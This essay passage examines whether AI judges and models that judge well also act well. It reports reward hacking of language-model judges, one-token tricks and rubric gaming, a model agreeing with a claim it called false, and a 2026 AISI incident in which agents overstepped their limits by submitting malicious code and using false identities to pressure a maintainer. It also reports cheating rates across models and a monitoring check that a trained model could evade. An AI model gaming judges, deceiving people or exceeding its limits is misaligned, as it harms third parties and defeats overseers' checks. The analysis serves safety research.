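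But the judging model still has to interpret the principles. A principle against harm does not define harm, and honesty and care can conflict when a grieving man asks whether he could have saved his father. Hibbard rejected laws for machines in 2001 because of this ambiguity. With a constitution, one model interprets the rules, and training pushes another towards whatever the first will accept. Written principles also leave undetermined cases unsettled. If people disagree about whether electrode pleasure is true happiness, an instruction to promote happiness leaves the choice to the model that applies it.

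### A judge under optimisation pressure

Barnett suggested that developers could in principle connect a value function to a system that maximises it. A language model whose ratings of ordinary answers match people's might be unreliable when used this way, because the system would search for whatever the model overrates.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues saw a mild example of this divergence when they trained models for too long on a reward based on the AI's preferences. Some models became overly harsh, and others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. A reader might welcome that sentence once, in the right conversation, but the reward evidently favoured it in many others.

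*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme failure in language models that judged whether responses were correct by comparing them with a reference answer. The judges often accepted responses containing only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only short openings like these. They then trained a new judge on many examples of empty openings labelled as wrong, which made it far harder to fool in this way. This fix worked because the researchers had seen the trick, and it does not protect the judge against tricks that no model has found yet.

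A judge can be very accurate and still reward mostly wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts, and the judge accepts every correct solution but also 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones. In a million attempts, it will accept about 100 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones. The judge is right about 99.9% of the attempts, yet about 91% of the answers it rewards are wrong. Training on those rewards will make similar wrong answers more common.

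Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to a particular question, to make its task easier. Suppose someone asks whether to take a painkiller with their blood pressure tablets. A rubric might give two points for mentioning a possible interaction, one for asking which tablets they take and one for suggesting they talk to a pharmacist. An answer could earn all four points and also recommend a dangerous dose. The rubric's author can subtract points for that, but only if they think of it. Yudkowsky foresaw the same problem with labelled examples. A broad principle such as "avoid harm" covers dangers the author didn't list, but it is harder to check than a specific criterion because the judge has to notice the error unprompted.

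Wang and colleagues include rubric graders among the evaluators that trained models can learn to manipulate. They argue that this happens because a judge compresses everything people care about into a score, so very different answers can receive the same one. For example, a flawed judge may score a valid proof and an invented argument equally, and if the invented argument is easier to produce, training will favour it. A language model used as a judge also passes on its own biases. Updating the judge as the trained model changes may not help, because the two can come to share the same blind spots.

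Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true goal worse, even in experiments designed to look for the effect, so the survey's claim that reward hacking is "the inevitable consequence" of optimising such compressed scores is too strong. Unlike ordinary reward models, language-model judges can also reason before giving a score, run a program, look up a citation, or follow an instruction to ignore length. These abilities remove some of the errors a system could exploit. How many remain depends on the judge and on how developers train against it.

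### Judging an action and carrying it out

A model can also recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In the long arguments that Tang and colleagues staged, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user's false claim would be a lie, and then agreed. A much more serious example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

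AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of what AI agents can do in cyberattacks. For the test, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In late July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that some agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

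AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily (2026), AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods. It also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that a model with alignment training would need to be told. The test therefore put the models under unusual pressure and is weak evidence of how often they would behave like this in ordinary use. But a person with sound values would not normally need a specific instruction not to trick a stranger.

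In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately about the same conduct, it often said that an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

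This is strong evidence against the idea that a model that judges well will also behave well, but it does not show the cause. The model may not have believed that the person was real, in which case it acted from a mistaken belief rather than indifference. Or a direct question may bring up what the model has learned about harm, while a long technical task brings up what it has learned about finishing tasks. Similarly, people sometimes condemn a shortcut in conversation but take it at work under a deadline. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

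Other tests suggest that behaviour varies far more between models than judgement does. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in early December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. The tracker doesn't test whether agents know that cheating is wrong, but a recent model that cheats in most runs could very likely still recognise cheating if someone described it. The differences more likely come from how developers trained the models to act, though more capable models may also cheat less because they can finish more of the tasks honestly.

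The range of cheating rates counts against both extreme positions. If good judgement automatically produced good conduct, no model this capable should cheat in more than half of its runs. But a rate of 0.8% would be hard to explain if nobody could get a model to act on what it knows. We cannot infer a model's motives from a low rate, because Bensinger's system that makes diamonds for the sake of pi would also have one. And an agent that cheated in 0.8% of a million tasks would cheat 8,000 times, although ordinary tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios.

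During the debate over his post, Bensinger asked for concrete ways in which better language understanding would make a powerful system safer. One possible way is to use a model's judgement to check its conduct. If a model condemns an action when asked about it separately, developers can give a second copy a description of each risky action before the first copy carries it out, and block the actions that the second copy condemns. This can work even if the first copy does not care about the person it would harm, but the second copy needs an accurate description. The check becomes less reliable if developers also train the first copy to avoid being blocked, because it could learn to describe a harmful action in terms that the second copy accepts.
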